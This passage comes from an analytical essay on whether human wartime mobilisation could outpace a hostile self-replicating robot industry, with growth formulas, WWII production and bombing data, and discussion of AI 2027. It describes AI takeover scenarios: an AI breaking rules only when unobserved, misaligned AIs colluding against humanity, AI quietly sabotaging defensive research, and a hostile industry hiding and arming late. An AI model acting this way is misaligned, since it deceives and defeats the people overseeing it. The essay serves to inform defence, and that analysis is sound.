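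But a car plant cannot make its own presses, welding robots or buildings, and a ton of precision machinery takes far more work to make than a ton of car. Much of a car's weight also reaches the plant as steel, batteries and finished parts, so a fair comparison would include the mines, mills, power stations and suppliers the plant depends on. If those weighed four times as much as the plant itself, the whole chain would take two years to produce its own weight in cars.

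The estimate shows that factories can handle a lot of material for their size, so they need not take decades to produce the weight of a new factory. It can't establish a one-year doubling time. Studies that compare the value of capital with the value of what it produces provide better support. One of these, by Davidson and Hadshar, also gives about a year. The appendix says its authors broadly agree with an earlier Forethought treatment of the subject, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

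### What the authors say now

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. They considered 2027 one of the most likely years for AI to take off, but many of the specific events unlikely. He still described the industrial growth in the same order, with AI directing people to build robots and the robots then building more factories. He called robot doubling times "kind of hard to predict exactly", and said he and his co-authors did not feel strongly about how long the AI would wait before taking over.

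The *AI 2027* scenario has AI automating coding in early 2027. By late 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median estimate of late 2029 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that estimate up to mid-2028.

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's newer scenario, came out in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a prediction, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with agreed limits on AI progress and robot production, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, which works out to a doubling every 16 months. The group has changed its mind about when the growth might start, but still expects it to be very fast.

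### Growth that speeds up

The argument so far has used a constant doubling time, but Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shrink as the industry learns to make robots more cheaply. If a robot costs half as much to build, the same industry can build twice as many in a year, and its growth rate doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Their estimate relies on learning curves, which describe how the cost of a product tends to fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Forethought collected figures for how many doublings it takes to halve the cost. The range is 1 to 2.5 for computer hardware and similar goods, 1 to 10 for chemicals, and 2 to 10 for energy technologies. The figure for the economy as a whole is 3, which means costs fall by about 21% per doubling. The investment firm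 ARK Invest gives a figure of 1 for robots but does not provide the underlying data.

If a robot industry starts at 0.1% of human output and human output then surges tenfold, the industry needs 13.3 doublings to catch up. At a constant rate of one doubling a year, that takes 13.3 years. If the first doubling takes a year but the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the industry catches up in 5.7 years. The first three doublings take 3 years, the next three 1.5, the next three 0.75, the next three about 0.4, and the last 1.3 about a month. If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings instead, catching up takes 8.3 years.

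The table shows how this changes the value of a surge, in years until crossover.

| Surge multiple | Constant growth rate | Growth rate doubles after every five doublings | Growth rate doubles after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surge | 10.0 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 16.6 | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 9.4 | 5.9 |

A tenfold surge gains 40 months if the growth rate is constant, 10 months if growth speeds up after every five doublings, and 4 months if it speeds up after every three. Each further increase in the surge gains less time, because the doublings it adds are the last and shortest. The total in the right-hand column can never exceed six years, because 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on stays below 6 however many terms are added.

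No real industry could speed up forever. In the three-doublings case, the last stretch requires a doubling time of about three weeks. But most of the time saved comes from the early steps, so the crossover would still come after 6.3 years if the doubling time never fell below three months. The fast end of Davidson and Hadshar's range is harder to take literally. If the growth rate doubled with every doubling of the stock, the crossover would come after about two years, but the thirteenth doubling would take about two hours.

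The steps also delay the speed-up. If costs fell smoothly at the same overall pace, the 5.7 years would become 4.1 and the 8.3 would become 6.1.

In Forethought's 2026 conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discussed why the case for this kind of self-reinforcing improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. They also discussed the possibility of weekly doublings.

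### Whether learning curves hold for a whole industry

Most learning curves describe a single product or sector, while a self-replicating industry needs everything from gears to power stations. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if one essential kind of capital has a worse learning curve than robots do, and nothing can replace it, it could hold back the whole system.

This matters more when a larger share of the cost of expanding the industry never falls. If half the cost declines along the three-doublings curve and the other half never falls, the growth rate can at most double, and the crossover in the example comes after 9.5 years instead of 5.7. If only a tenth of the cost never falls, the crossover comes after 6.5 years.

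The figure of three doublings covers the whole economy, including its slow sectors, but it appears to measure research effort rather than production. It comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said the study found that research effort on computer chips rose 18-fold while computing per dollar rose a millionfold. That is about 4.2 doublings of effort for 20 halvings of cost, or 0.2 doublings per halving, which is the number in Forethought's table. The economy-wide figure therefore applies to a robot industry only if research grows along with it.

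Humanity's long experience making steel, cement and machine tools creates another difficulty. A robot industry that starts at 0.1% of human output needs ten doublings to match a year of ordinary human production, so its early output would add very little to that experience. Yet speeding up the early doublings would save the most time. Total production of humanoid robots could double quickly, however, because manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 of them when Davidson and Hadshar wrote.

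Research done by AI might supply the improvement that production experience did not. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI's cognitive abilities to take off before physical industry does, so a small robot industry would have an enormous research workforce from the start. They think the first doublings could take less than a year if that research quickly produced better technology.

Even without any learning, the robot industry in the example would overtake the surge, though later, if it kept doubling about once a year. Binder gives that pace for an automated economy in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*

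## The case that human industry can keep its lead

The crossover dates so far assume that people leave the robot industry alone while it doubles, and that human industry stops growing once its surge is complete. Either assumption could be wrong. People could attack the robot industry while it is small, or force it to divert output to defence by threatening it. They could also build their own self-replicating factories. Some of these arguments come from published work, and others follow only from the growth formulas.

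### A large lead for several years

Human industry is much larger than the robot industry for most of the time before the crossover. If the robot industry starts at 1% of human output and doubles every six months, human industry without a surge produces at least ten times as much as the robot industry for the first 1.7 years. A tenfold surge over three years extends that period to 3.3 years. If the doubling time is twelve months, the surge extends the period from 3.3 years to 6.6 years, but if it is three months, the surge extends the period only from ten months to fourteen.

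The ten-to-one threshold is arbitrary, and this argument is derived from the numbers, not taken from an author. *AI 2027* contains a related idea. The leading AI in the scenario breaks rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it is cautious because people still lead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons, so a risky move might let them stop it for good.

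Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, and two colleagues studied whether an AI could kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he concludes that it would need control of key physical systems, people who would help it and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without them. He is writing about extinction rather than industrial rivalry, but a small hostile robot industry would also need secrecy or human protection for as long as people could easily destroy it.

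The extra time helps only if people notice the threat and mobilise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Officials facing a cyberattack would at least know that something was wrong. They would have much less reason to act against factories that grew quietly and made useful goods.

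People might also mobilise against the wrong opponent. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China arm against each other. AIs plan the factories, so the build-up enlarges the industry that people would later have to outproduce.

### The rate of destruction that cancels growth

A small industry can be attacked before it has grown. If it doubles every D months, it multiplies its capacity by 2^(1/D) each month. To cancel that growth, attackers must destroy the following fraction of its capacity every month:

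**1 − 2^(−1/D)**

With a six-month doubling time, capacity grows from 100 to 112.2 in a month, so destroying 10.9% of it at the end of each month would stop the growth. Smaller losses would only slow it. The table shows the effect of losing 5% a month on a robot industry that starts at 1% of human output and faces a tenfold human surge.

| Doubling time | Monthly loss that cancels growth | Doubling time with a 5% monthly loss | Crossover without attacks | Crossover with a 5% monthly loss |
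|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.6% | 3.9 months | 2.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 6 months | 10.9% | 10.8 months | 5.0 years | 9.0 years |
| 12 months | 5.6% | 107 months | 10.0 years | 89 years |

The same attacks that nearly stop an industry that doubles every twelve months would delay one that doubles every three months by less than a year.

The raids also have to continue, because a single raid that destroys half the robot industry sets it back by only one doubling time. Destroying nine-tenths of it sets it back by 3.32 doubling times, the same delay as a completed tenfold surge in human production.

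To stop the robot industry from growing, attackers need to destroy a constant percentage of it each month, so the amount they need to destroy rises as the industry grows. If it doubles every six months, then when it is 0.1% the size of ordinary human industry, they need to destroy capacity equal to about 0.01% of human industry each month. By the time it is half the size, they need to destroy more than 5% each month.

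### How German industry withstood bombing

The Allied bombing of Germany shows how hard it can be to reach such rates. German war production roughly tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944, during the bombing. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) divides the campaign into three phases. Until March 1943, the Allies dropped about 7,000 tons of bombs a quarter on economic targets, and war production did not suffer. From April 1943 to June 1944, they dropped 81,000 tons a quarter, and production still grew but fell a little short of its potential. After that, they dropped 285,000 tons a quarter, and production collapsed.

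Harrison and Voth cite an estimate that bombing destroyed about a sixth of the industrial capital in the part of Germany that Britain and the United States later occupied. If all of that loss occurred in the two years from April 1943, it averaged about 0.8% a month. Even if it all occurred in the last nine months, the average was only 2% a month, well under the 5.6% that would cancel growth with a twelve-month doubling time. Germany was also building new plant throughout, and by 1945 the gross value of industrial assets in West Germany was 20% higher than in 1936.

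Bombing can also stop a factory from working without destroying it. After the war, the British Bombing Survey Unit compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that were largely untouched. Between April 1943 and June 1944, total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7% short of output in the others, but war output fell only 6% short, because German officials shifted the losses onto civilian production. A robot industry that reinvested everything would have no civilian production to sacrifice, so any lost output would reduce its growth.

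Lost output does less harm than lost capacity, though. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* estimates that attacks between July 1943 and December 1944 cost Germany about 18,000 aircraft, a quarter of what its factories could have made. Reported production was 53,000. If a robot industry lost a quarter of its new machinery but kept all its existing capacity, its doubling time would rise from six months to eight. Starting at 1% of human industry's output, it would then take 6.6 years instead of 5.0 to overtake a tenfold human surge.

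A former director of the bombing survey wrote in Outlook India that the attacks on aircraft plants were "sadly useless" because fighter production rose in early 1944 after major raids. That increase is compatible with the survey's estimate, since output can rise and still be far below what it would have been without the raids. The shortfall is the relevant measure when the target is an industry that compounds.

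The effect of bombing on war production depended heavily on the target. Raids on Schweinfurt in 1943 destroyed up to half of Germany's ball-bearing capacity, but had no measurable effect on essential war production. Manufacturers economised on bearings, found substitutes and sent the remaining bearings to war work. Attacks on transport reduced production far more. The British survey compared 31 railway districts during 1944 and found that traffic collapsed in the 23 that bombers attacked, but not in the other 8. War production fell one or two months after rail traffic did.

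The parts of a self-replicating industry also depend on one another for supplies, so cutting power lines or shipments might halt its growth with much less destruction than the thresholds suggest. An industry on a single site would have fewer such links to cut but would be easier to hit.

The campaign was expensive and slow. According to *The United States Strategic Bombing Survey* (United States War Department, 1945), Britain devoted 40 to 50% of its war production to its air forces and the United States 35%, although those forces did much more than bomb German industry. German war production did not begin to fall until about 15 months after heavy bombing started in spring 1943. An industry that doubled every six months would grow nearly sixfold in that time.

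Germany was a much harder target than a young robot industry would be. It was a large economy with strong air defences, and British crews flying at night could not find anything smaller than a town. Guided weapons can now hit a single building. The bombing of Germany is therefore better evidence about attacks on a large, widespread robot industry than on one that has just started.

### Dispersal, concealment and shared factories

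One reply is that the robot industry would spread out. In the twelve months to November 1944, Germany relocated 4,100 factories to disperse its industry, and the work took more than 70% of the available construction materials. The scattered plants were less efficient, needed larger stocks and depended more on the railways. By German estimates, dispersal alone reduced the potential supply of Messerschmitt fighters by up to half between mid-1943 and early 1944. A robot industry would presumably have some of these problems too, and grow more slowly as a result, unless it had spread out from the beginning.

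It might also hide, which seems plausible while the industry is small but much less so as it keeps doubling. At today's energy use per unit of output, a robot industry with 1% of human output would need about 100 billion watts, roughly the electrical output of a hundred large nuclear reactors. People would notice an industry of that size, even if it could disguise its purpose.

Much of the robots' protection in *AI 2027* comes from disguise. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the zones where they work, displaced workers move there for high salaries, and early investors become so rich that other countries readily agree to host more zones. A government that bombed such an industry would destroy its own citizens' factories, investments and jobs. It would have to be very sure of the danger first, and by then the industry might be too large to destroy.

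### Arms at the expense of growth

If a fraction f of output goes to arms instead of new factories, the growth rate falls by the same fraction and the doubling time becomes

**D/(1 − f)**

A robot industry that doubles every six months when it reinvests all its output would double every eight months if it put a quarter of that output into arms, and every twelve if it put in half. If it started at 1% of human output and human industry then surged tenfold, its total output would overtake human industry's after 6.6 or 10.0 years, respectively, instead of 5.0. The formula may slightly overstate the delay, since it gives about 24 months for the half-reinvestment case that Binder puts at 20.

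The bombing of Germany shows how an attacker can force this trade-off on an opponent. More than half of the 93,000 military aircraft that Germany built after 1941 were fighters. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that air defence in 1944 took between a fifth and a half of German output of weapons, heavy ammunition, and optical and electronic products. If an industry with a six-month doubling time had to spend half its output on defence, a monthly loss of 5.6% would stop its growth, instead of 10.9%.

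The robot industry could avoid most of this loss by growing first and arming late. Suppose it starts with an output of 1 unit a year, can double every six months, and expects a war in exactly five years. If it spends half its output on arms throughout, it will have made about 22 units of arms by then. If it reinvests everything and switches entirely to arms 8.7 months before the war, it will have made about 272. The best time to switch is always 1.44 doubling times before the deadline. The zones in *AI 2027* follow a less extreme version of this plan, making some weapons from the start.

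An industry that follows this plan has no weapons of its own for more than four of the five years. It is also smallest and easiest to destroy during that time, so it would need some other protection. In *AI 2027*, the armed forces of the two governments provide that protection because they believe the factories are theirs.

A small permanent guard would slow growth only a little, but it would be a weak defence. Spending a tenth of output on arms raises a six-month doubling time to 6.7 months and delays the crossover from 5.0 years to 5.5. In the earlier example of a country with 1,000 units of output, a robot industry with 10 units would make 1 unit of arms a year, while the country makes 20 in peacetime and 600 at the peak of its surge.

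If the robot industry armed late and people waited until it began to make weapons, they would have about 17 months of warning with a twelve-month doubling time, nine with a six-month one and four with a three-month one, all shorter than a three-year ramp. The real warning would be somewhat longer, because factories that build machine tools could not switch to missiles immediately. Even so, people would do better to respond to the industry's size than to wait for its weapons.

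### Self-replicating factories on the human side

People might also use the same technology. Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the general version of this argument in *My response to AI 2027*. He objects that the AI 2027 scenario lets the leading AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities barely change. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can equip buildings with air filters, germicidal lamps and sensors that detect new viruses. He is concerned mainly with defence against biological weapons, hacking and manipulation, but the same reasoning applies to factories.

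If human industry doubles every D_h years without levelling off, and D is also in years, the earlier ramp formula becomes

**t = log₂(1/s) ÷ (1/D − 1/D_h)**

The table uses a starting share of 0.1% and a six-month doubling time for the robot industry.

| Human doubling time | Years until crossover |
|---|---|
| No growth | 5.0 |
| 24 months | 6.6 |
| 12 months | 10.0 |
| 8 months | 19.9 |
| 6 months | Never |

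Human industry that doubled every 24 months would delay the crossover by as much as a completed tenfold surge does. Much faster doubling would delay it longer than any surge on record, because each further year of growth adds to the delay.

Even with equal technology, human industry could grow more slowly than robot industry because people consume part of what it makes. If both sides could double every six months by reinvesting everything, but people consumed half of their output, human industry would double every twelve months and lose its lead after ten years. If wartime controls cut consumption to a quarter, it would double every eight months and keep its lead for twenty years. The human side must also choose between arms and growth, and mobilisation may help more by raising investment than by raising arms output, at least while the opponent is small.

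The table also assumes that all of human industry starts compounding on the first day, which favors the human side. More realistically, people would begin with a few self-replicating factories alongside their ordinary ones. Suppose these equal 1% of ordinary human industry, the hostile robot industry equals 0.1%, and both double every six months. The human lead in total industry falls from about 1,000 to 1 at the start to 11 to 1 after five years, and then settles at 10 to 1. The long-run lead depends on the size of each side's self-replicating industry when both are compounding. The world's steel mills and car plants matter less and less, except as a source of early machines.

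If human industry starts late, it permanently loses part of its lead. If human industry as a whole could match the six-month doubling time but began two years late, the robot industry would by then have grown from 0.1% of its size to 1.6%, and the human lead would stay at about 60 to 1. After a four-year delay, it would stay at about 4 to 1.

People disagree about how much harm a short delay would do. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) thinks that defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose, partly because the stronger AI could sabotage their defences or find a strategy they had not considered. Tom Davidson replied that six months seems fine when building physical infrastructure takes years. Kokotajlo's worry about sabotage applies whatever the doubling time of industry, but for industrial output alone, Davidson's view depends on it. A six-month delay reduces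 output by a factor of 1.4 if industry doubles every year, 4 if it doubles every three months, and 64 if it doubles every month.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In the Forethought analysis *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson set aside military intervention and asked whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output through growth alone.

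His main argument is that leads widen when growth accelerates. He expects a fully automated economy to grow faster as it gets bigger. He illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose two economies follow it from starting outputs of 60 and 40. When the first has grown tenfold, to 600, the second has grown only 2.5-fold, to 100, so the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 6. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period.

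If size speeds up growth in this way, it helps whichever side is larger. Human industry would start far ahead of a small robot industry and could extend its lead if it had the same technology and reinvested as much. Without that technology, its size would not help it grow faster.

One objection Davidson considers is that countries that trade grow as a bloc, so a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He finds it plausible that the United States could rise from about 25% to about 70%, citing Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade might temporarily cut output to a third. But if everyone's output fell by the same proportion, the leader would keep its share, and the loss would be brief if output doubled every year or faster.

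Davidson finds one objection most convincing: technology spreads. The leader has to make discoveries, which others can then copy. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might, for example, direct workers in German factories to build advanced robots, and those robots would be in Germany. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

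This supports the idea that people would get self-replicating factories too, if commercial competition worked as it usually does. A hostile AI would be under less pressure to sell them. Davidson similarly expects a single AI company to be better coordinated than a country, and so better able to avoid trades that help its rivals.

The company is also the closer match to a small robot industry. In Davidson's example, it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital when the rest of the world has about $400 trillion, a starting share of 0.25%. He gives it nine months to catch up before rivals match its AI, so its capital would have to double 8.6 times, or about once a month. Davidson thought this unlikely because he expected physical capital to double about once a year at first, and at that pace catching up would take 8.6 years. In a later note he called it more plausible, because the company's AI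 might by then have improved itself far beyond human level. He also expected governments to have strong national security reasons to intervene.

### Who controls the human side's robots

A lead in robots is worth little if the opponent controls them. In the example with two self-replicating industries, people are ahead by 11 to 1 after five years. If half of their robot industry then changed sides, the two sides would be roughly level, and no production surge could make up for such a sudden loss.

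In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs have different goals but agree to support each other against humanity, and a successor they design together ends up running all of the robots in both countries. Until then the two industries had looked like rivals, and each government could have counted its own as protection against the other's.

Vitalik Buterin accepts that his defences work only if local authorities run physical security with systems that are not all controlled by the leading AI, if that AI cannot disable everyone's defences by hacking, and if it does not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on choices governments make over the next few years.

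In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected that the defensive technology would come from AI. If the best AIs were all allied, they could fail to make the technology needed to block a takeover, or make poor versions of it. Having many AI companies might not help, because they train their models on similar data with similar methods. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs would probably be willing and able to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter thought one of these AIs might prefer to side with people in return for a larger share, though others doubted that people could enforce such a deal.

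Davidson was more hopeful that people would notice sabotage. A company could ask both its AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts found a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence against the AI, and the company could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that such evidence would be conclusive. An AI could visibly fund many worthwhile projects and neglect only those that threatened its plans, and anyone who grew suspicious would struggle to convince their colleagues. Finnveden replied that pressure from the whole company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and where only a few junior employees were worried.

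## How far and how fast wartime output has risen

The crossover dates above assume that mobilisation multiplies human output by three or by ten within three years. That range fits arms production as a whole in the Second World War fairly well. The six main arms producers together made 4.9 times as much in 1943 as in 1940. Output of some single products grew much more, and total national output grew much less.

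### Single products

Denain and Rivière compared the yearly growth of several products before and after a sudden jump in demand. The last column of the table shows the total growth that three years at the faster rate would produce.

| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Three years at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 22 |
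| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 89 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 7.0 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 100 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.9 |

Three of these products would grow more than tenfold, but single products are a poor guide to what a whole economy can do. Few of them keep up such rates for long. According to Mark Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998), American factories made 27,000 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1942, 38,500 in 1943 and only 20,500 in 1944.

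Very high growth multiples also tend to start from very low output. Before the war, the United States got most of its rubber from plantations in Asia and made almost none synthetically. Japan's conquests cut off the plantations, and by 1944 synthetic rubber had filled the gap, so the new industry's enormous growth mostly replaced a lost import. The same pattern holds for metals. According to Rockoff (2016), *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, American magnesium output rose 72-fold from its 1939 level and aluminium output 6.9-fold. Steel, already a giant industry, rose only 1.8-fold.

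A country can also make more of one weapon while making less of another. The Soviet Union built 230,000 mortars in 1942 and 7,100 in 1944, while its yearly output of combat aircraft rose by half. Total Soviet arms production did not collapse with mortar output, but it grew less than aircraft output.

### Arms production as a whole

In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed economics and planning at the US War Production Board, estimated the main belligerents' arms output at 1944 American munitions prices. The table gives his figures, in billions of dollars, as they appear in Mark Harrison's *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988). The totals and multiples are calculated from those figures.

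| Country | 1935–39 yearly average | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Multiple, 1940–43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 25 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Britain | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 3.1 |
| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 | 2.8 |
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 2.3 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
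| Total | 5.2 | 17 | 28 | 53 | 82.5 | 93.5 | 4.9 |

The United States accounts for more than half of the increase between 1940 and 1943. The other countries' output grew only 2.9-fold. Most of them had begun to rearm in the 1930s, so part of their surge had already happened by 1940. British output in 1940 was seven times its average for 1935 to 1939.

The measured growth therefore depends heavily on the starting year. The total grew 3.3-fold from 1941 to 1944, and 18-fold over the roughly seven years from the late 1930s to 1944. The United States after 1940 is the clearest case of a large country going from peacetime production to full mobilisation in about three years, and its wartime output grew well over tenfold.

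The measured increase in war output depends on what is counted. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) compiles several estimates for the United States at constant prices. Munitions output rose 20-fold between 1940 and 1943, according to the War Production Board. In the economist John Kendrick's series, all national security spending rose 27-fold. If the board's measure also includes military construction and new war factories, the increase is only 7.4-fold.

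All of these figures are uncertain because weapons such as tanks have no ordinary market price. Many wartime contracts paid manufacturers their costs plus a profit, so the contract price is a poor measure of a weapon's value. The economist Simon Kuznets tried to correct for this. He estimated that in early 1943 American war industries were about 75% as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939, because they had had less time to learn the work.

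American munitions output also did not grow at a steady percentage rate. By the War Production Board's figures, it tripled in 1941, grew 3.7-fold in 1942 and 1.8-fold in 1943, and then rose by only 9% in 1944. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested the monthly index for changes in trend and found a sharp acceleration in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and a reversal in December 1943, with no clear change of pace in between. Output rose by roughly the same amount each month for about two years. The straight line in the drone example therefore describes the American surge better than constant percentage growth does, and cubing one good year's multiplier overstates what three years can achieve.

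### The ceiling on a surge

The arithmetic behind the earlier example, in which a country's arms output rose thirtyfold, can be written as a formula:

**largest multiple = (highest share ÷ starting share) × growth of total output**

Both shares are fractions of national output, and growth is a factor, so an economy that expands by 40% has a growth of 1.4.

Christopher Tassava, in an overview of the American war economy, puts defence spending at 1.64% of GDP in 1940 and 32.23% in 1943. That share rose 19.7-fold while his figure for real GDP rose 1.35-fold, so real defence spending rose about 26-fold. In Kendrick's figures, the share rose from 2.2% to 42.1% and real GDP grew 1.41-fold, which implies a 27-fold rise. Tassava's shares are lower partly because he uses federal budget tables. The budget year then ended in June, so his 1943 figure leaves out the second half of that year.

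A country that already spends 20% of its output on arms has much less room to increase arms production. If it could raise that share to 60% while its economy grew by a fifth, its arms output would rise 3.6-fold. If the share reached only 45% and the economy did not grow, arms output would rise 2.25-fold. Without growth, a fivefold increase would take the country's entire output.

For past wars, the formula is only an accounting of military spending, but it can still help test how closely weapons output followed that spending. The next table compares the formula's results for 1940 to 1943 with Goldsmith's estimates. The American shares come from Kendrick and the others from Harrison's 1998 overview.

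| Country | Military share, 1940 | Military share, 1943 | Growth of total output | Multiple from the formula | Multiple for munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.2% | 42.1% | 1.41 | 27 | 25 |
| Soviet Union | 17% | 61% | 0.73 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Germany | 40% | 70% | 1.10 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Japan | 22% | 43% | 1.01 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Britain | 44% | 55% | 1.14 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The formula closely matches the growth in munitions output for the United States and the Soviet Union, but Japanese and British output grew more than twice as much as it predicts. This is probably because military spending also covers soldiers' pay, construction and new factories. A country that spends heavily on factories in its first year gets the weapons later, without raising its military share further. Finding the ceiling for one good, such as drones, would require the share of output that goes to it.

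### How high the share can go

The wartime peaks in Mark Harrison's table often exceed the rough ceiling of 35 to 45% of GDP given earlier. The United States reached about 45%, Britain 55%, the Soviet Union 61% and Germany 70%. Japan reached 76% in 1944, shortly before its economy collapsed.

Some of these peaks relied on other countries' output. Britain and the Soviet Union received American supplies, and Germany took goods from the countries it occupied. Mark Harrison's 1988 study separates what each country used for the war from what it supplied from its own production. In 1943 Germany's war effort equalled 76% of its net national product, but only 60% after subtracting net imports. The figure for the Soviet Union falls from 76% to 58%, and for Britain from 57% to 47%. For the United States, which supplied others, domestic output devoted to the war came to 53%. These percentages are slightly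 higher than shares of GDP would be, because net national product subtracts the wear and tear on buildings and machines.

If most of humanity mobilised against a robot industry, there would be no one left to import from. The range of 47 to 60% is therefore the better guide, and even those shares might be hard to sustain. The Soviet Union devoted 66% of its own output to the war in 1942, and Harrison doubts it could have kept that up for more than a year.

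Poor countries would probably pull the worldwide figure down further. Harrison argues in his 1998 overview that poor economies tended to disintegrate under mass mobilisation. Once factories made weapons instead of consumer goods, farmers had little to buy and stopped sending food to the cities. This happened in China after Japan attacked in 1937. The Soviet Union was an exception, partly because the state could force farms to deliver food. Italy, which depended on imported fuel and materials, never got above 23%.

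When the military share does rise, it can rise quickly. The largest two-year increase was 44 percentage points in the Soviet Union, 38 in Britain and about 31 in the United States. At the American pace, a country would go from 2% to almost 50% in three years, so the assumed three-year ramp looks reasonable for a large industrial country starting near peacetime levels.

### Growth of the whole economy

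Total output grew far less than arms output. Kendrick's figures show American GDP rising 32% between 1941 and 1944. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* reports that output rose 60% for raw materials and 300% for manufactured goods between 1940 and 1944. The 300% figure is hard to reconcile with Kendrick's. If manufacturing had been a quarter of the economy in 1940, that rise alone would have increased GDP by 75%, but Kendrick's figures show GDP growing by 52% from 1940 to 1944.

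Even this growth relied partly on workers the Depression had left idle. In 1939, 11.3% of the American labour force was unemployed and another 5.9% worked in government job-creation schemes. By 1944 unemployment was 1.2% and the schemes had ended. Rockoff warns against making too much of this, since unemployment averaged only 6% in 1941, before the steepest part of the surge. But a country that began with full employment would have fewer people to draw on.

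The Soviet Union raised arms output while its economy shrank. Official figures that Mark Harrison examines in *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945* suggest that total industrial production stayed below its prewar level until 1944, mainly because Germany occupied so much of the country.

A comparison of the robot industry with all human industry, not just arms production, should therefore use a surge multiple of about 1.3 to 1.5. If the robot industry starts with a 1% share and doubles every six months, the crossover comes after 3.6 years with a multiple of 1.4 and after 5.0 years with a tenfold surge. If the starting share refers to arms production and human arms output rises 25-fold, as America's did, the crossover comes after 5.6 years.

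### Workers and factories

Mark Harrison estimated in 1988 that by 1943, 45% of British workers and 54% of Soviet workers were in uniform or in war industry. Britain seems to have been able to sustain at most about one soldier and one war worker for every two people supplying them with food, clothing and other necessities. Taking more people for the army would have left soldiers without weapons or war workers without necessities. In March 1941 Churchill therefore limited the ground forces to two million.

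The American surge in munitions output came more from higher output per worker than from added workers. Employment in the munitions industries rose 2.3-fold, from 4.4 million in September 1940 to 10.2 million in September 1943, while munitions output per worker rose nearly eightfold. Most of the workers in these industries were probably making civilian goods in 1940, so much of the gain would reflect conversion to arms. New plants also hired and trained people before they could deliver much. Once these plants were running, output per worker rose only another 13% from September 1943 to December 1944.

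Longer production runs helped too. Shipyards that built the same design repeatedly could cut parts from standard templates. In aircraft factories, experienced workers spent much of 1942 training recruits. From 1943, new plants that specialised in a single model produced far more per hour.

Building the plants took time and money. Rockoff cites an estimate that the United States spent $29 billion on manufacturing buildings and equipment during the war, equivalent as a share of the economy to about $3 trillion in 2016. Some projects went quickly. The government awarded contracts for the Big Inch oil pipeline in July 1942, and oil was flowing through it by February 1943. A presidential committee chose a type of synthetic rubber in September 1942, and a plant for one of its main ingredients was running by May 1943. But Denain and Rivière note that the synthetic rubber industry as a whole took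 four years to build, even with wartime urgency and government money.

Building too many plants could also hold back production. Britain and the United States both finished some arms plants that they could not run because they lacked workers or materials. The steel and labour used to build those plants would have produced more if they had gone straight into weapons.

### The dispute over whether the targets were feasible

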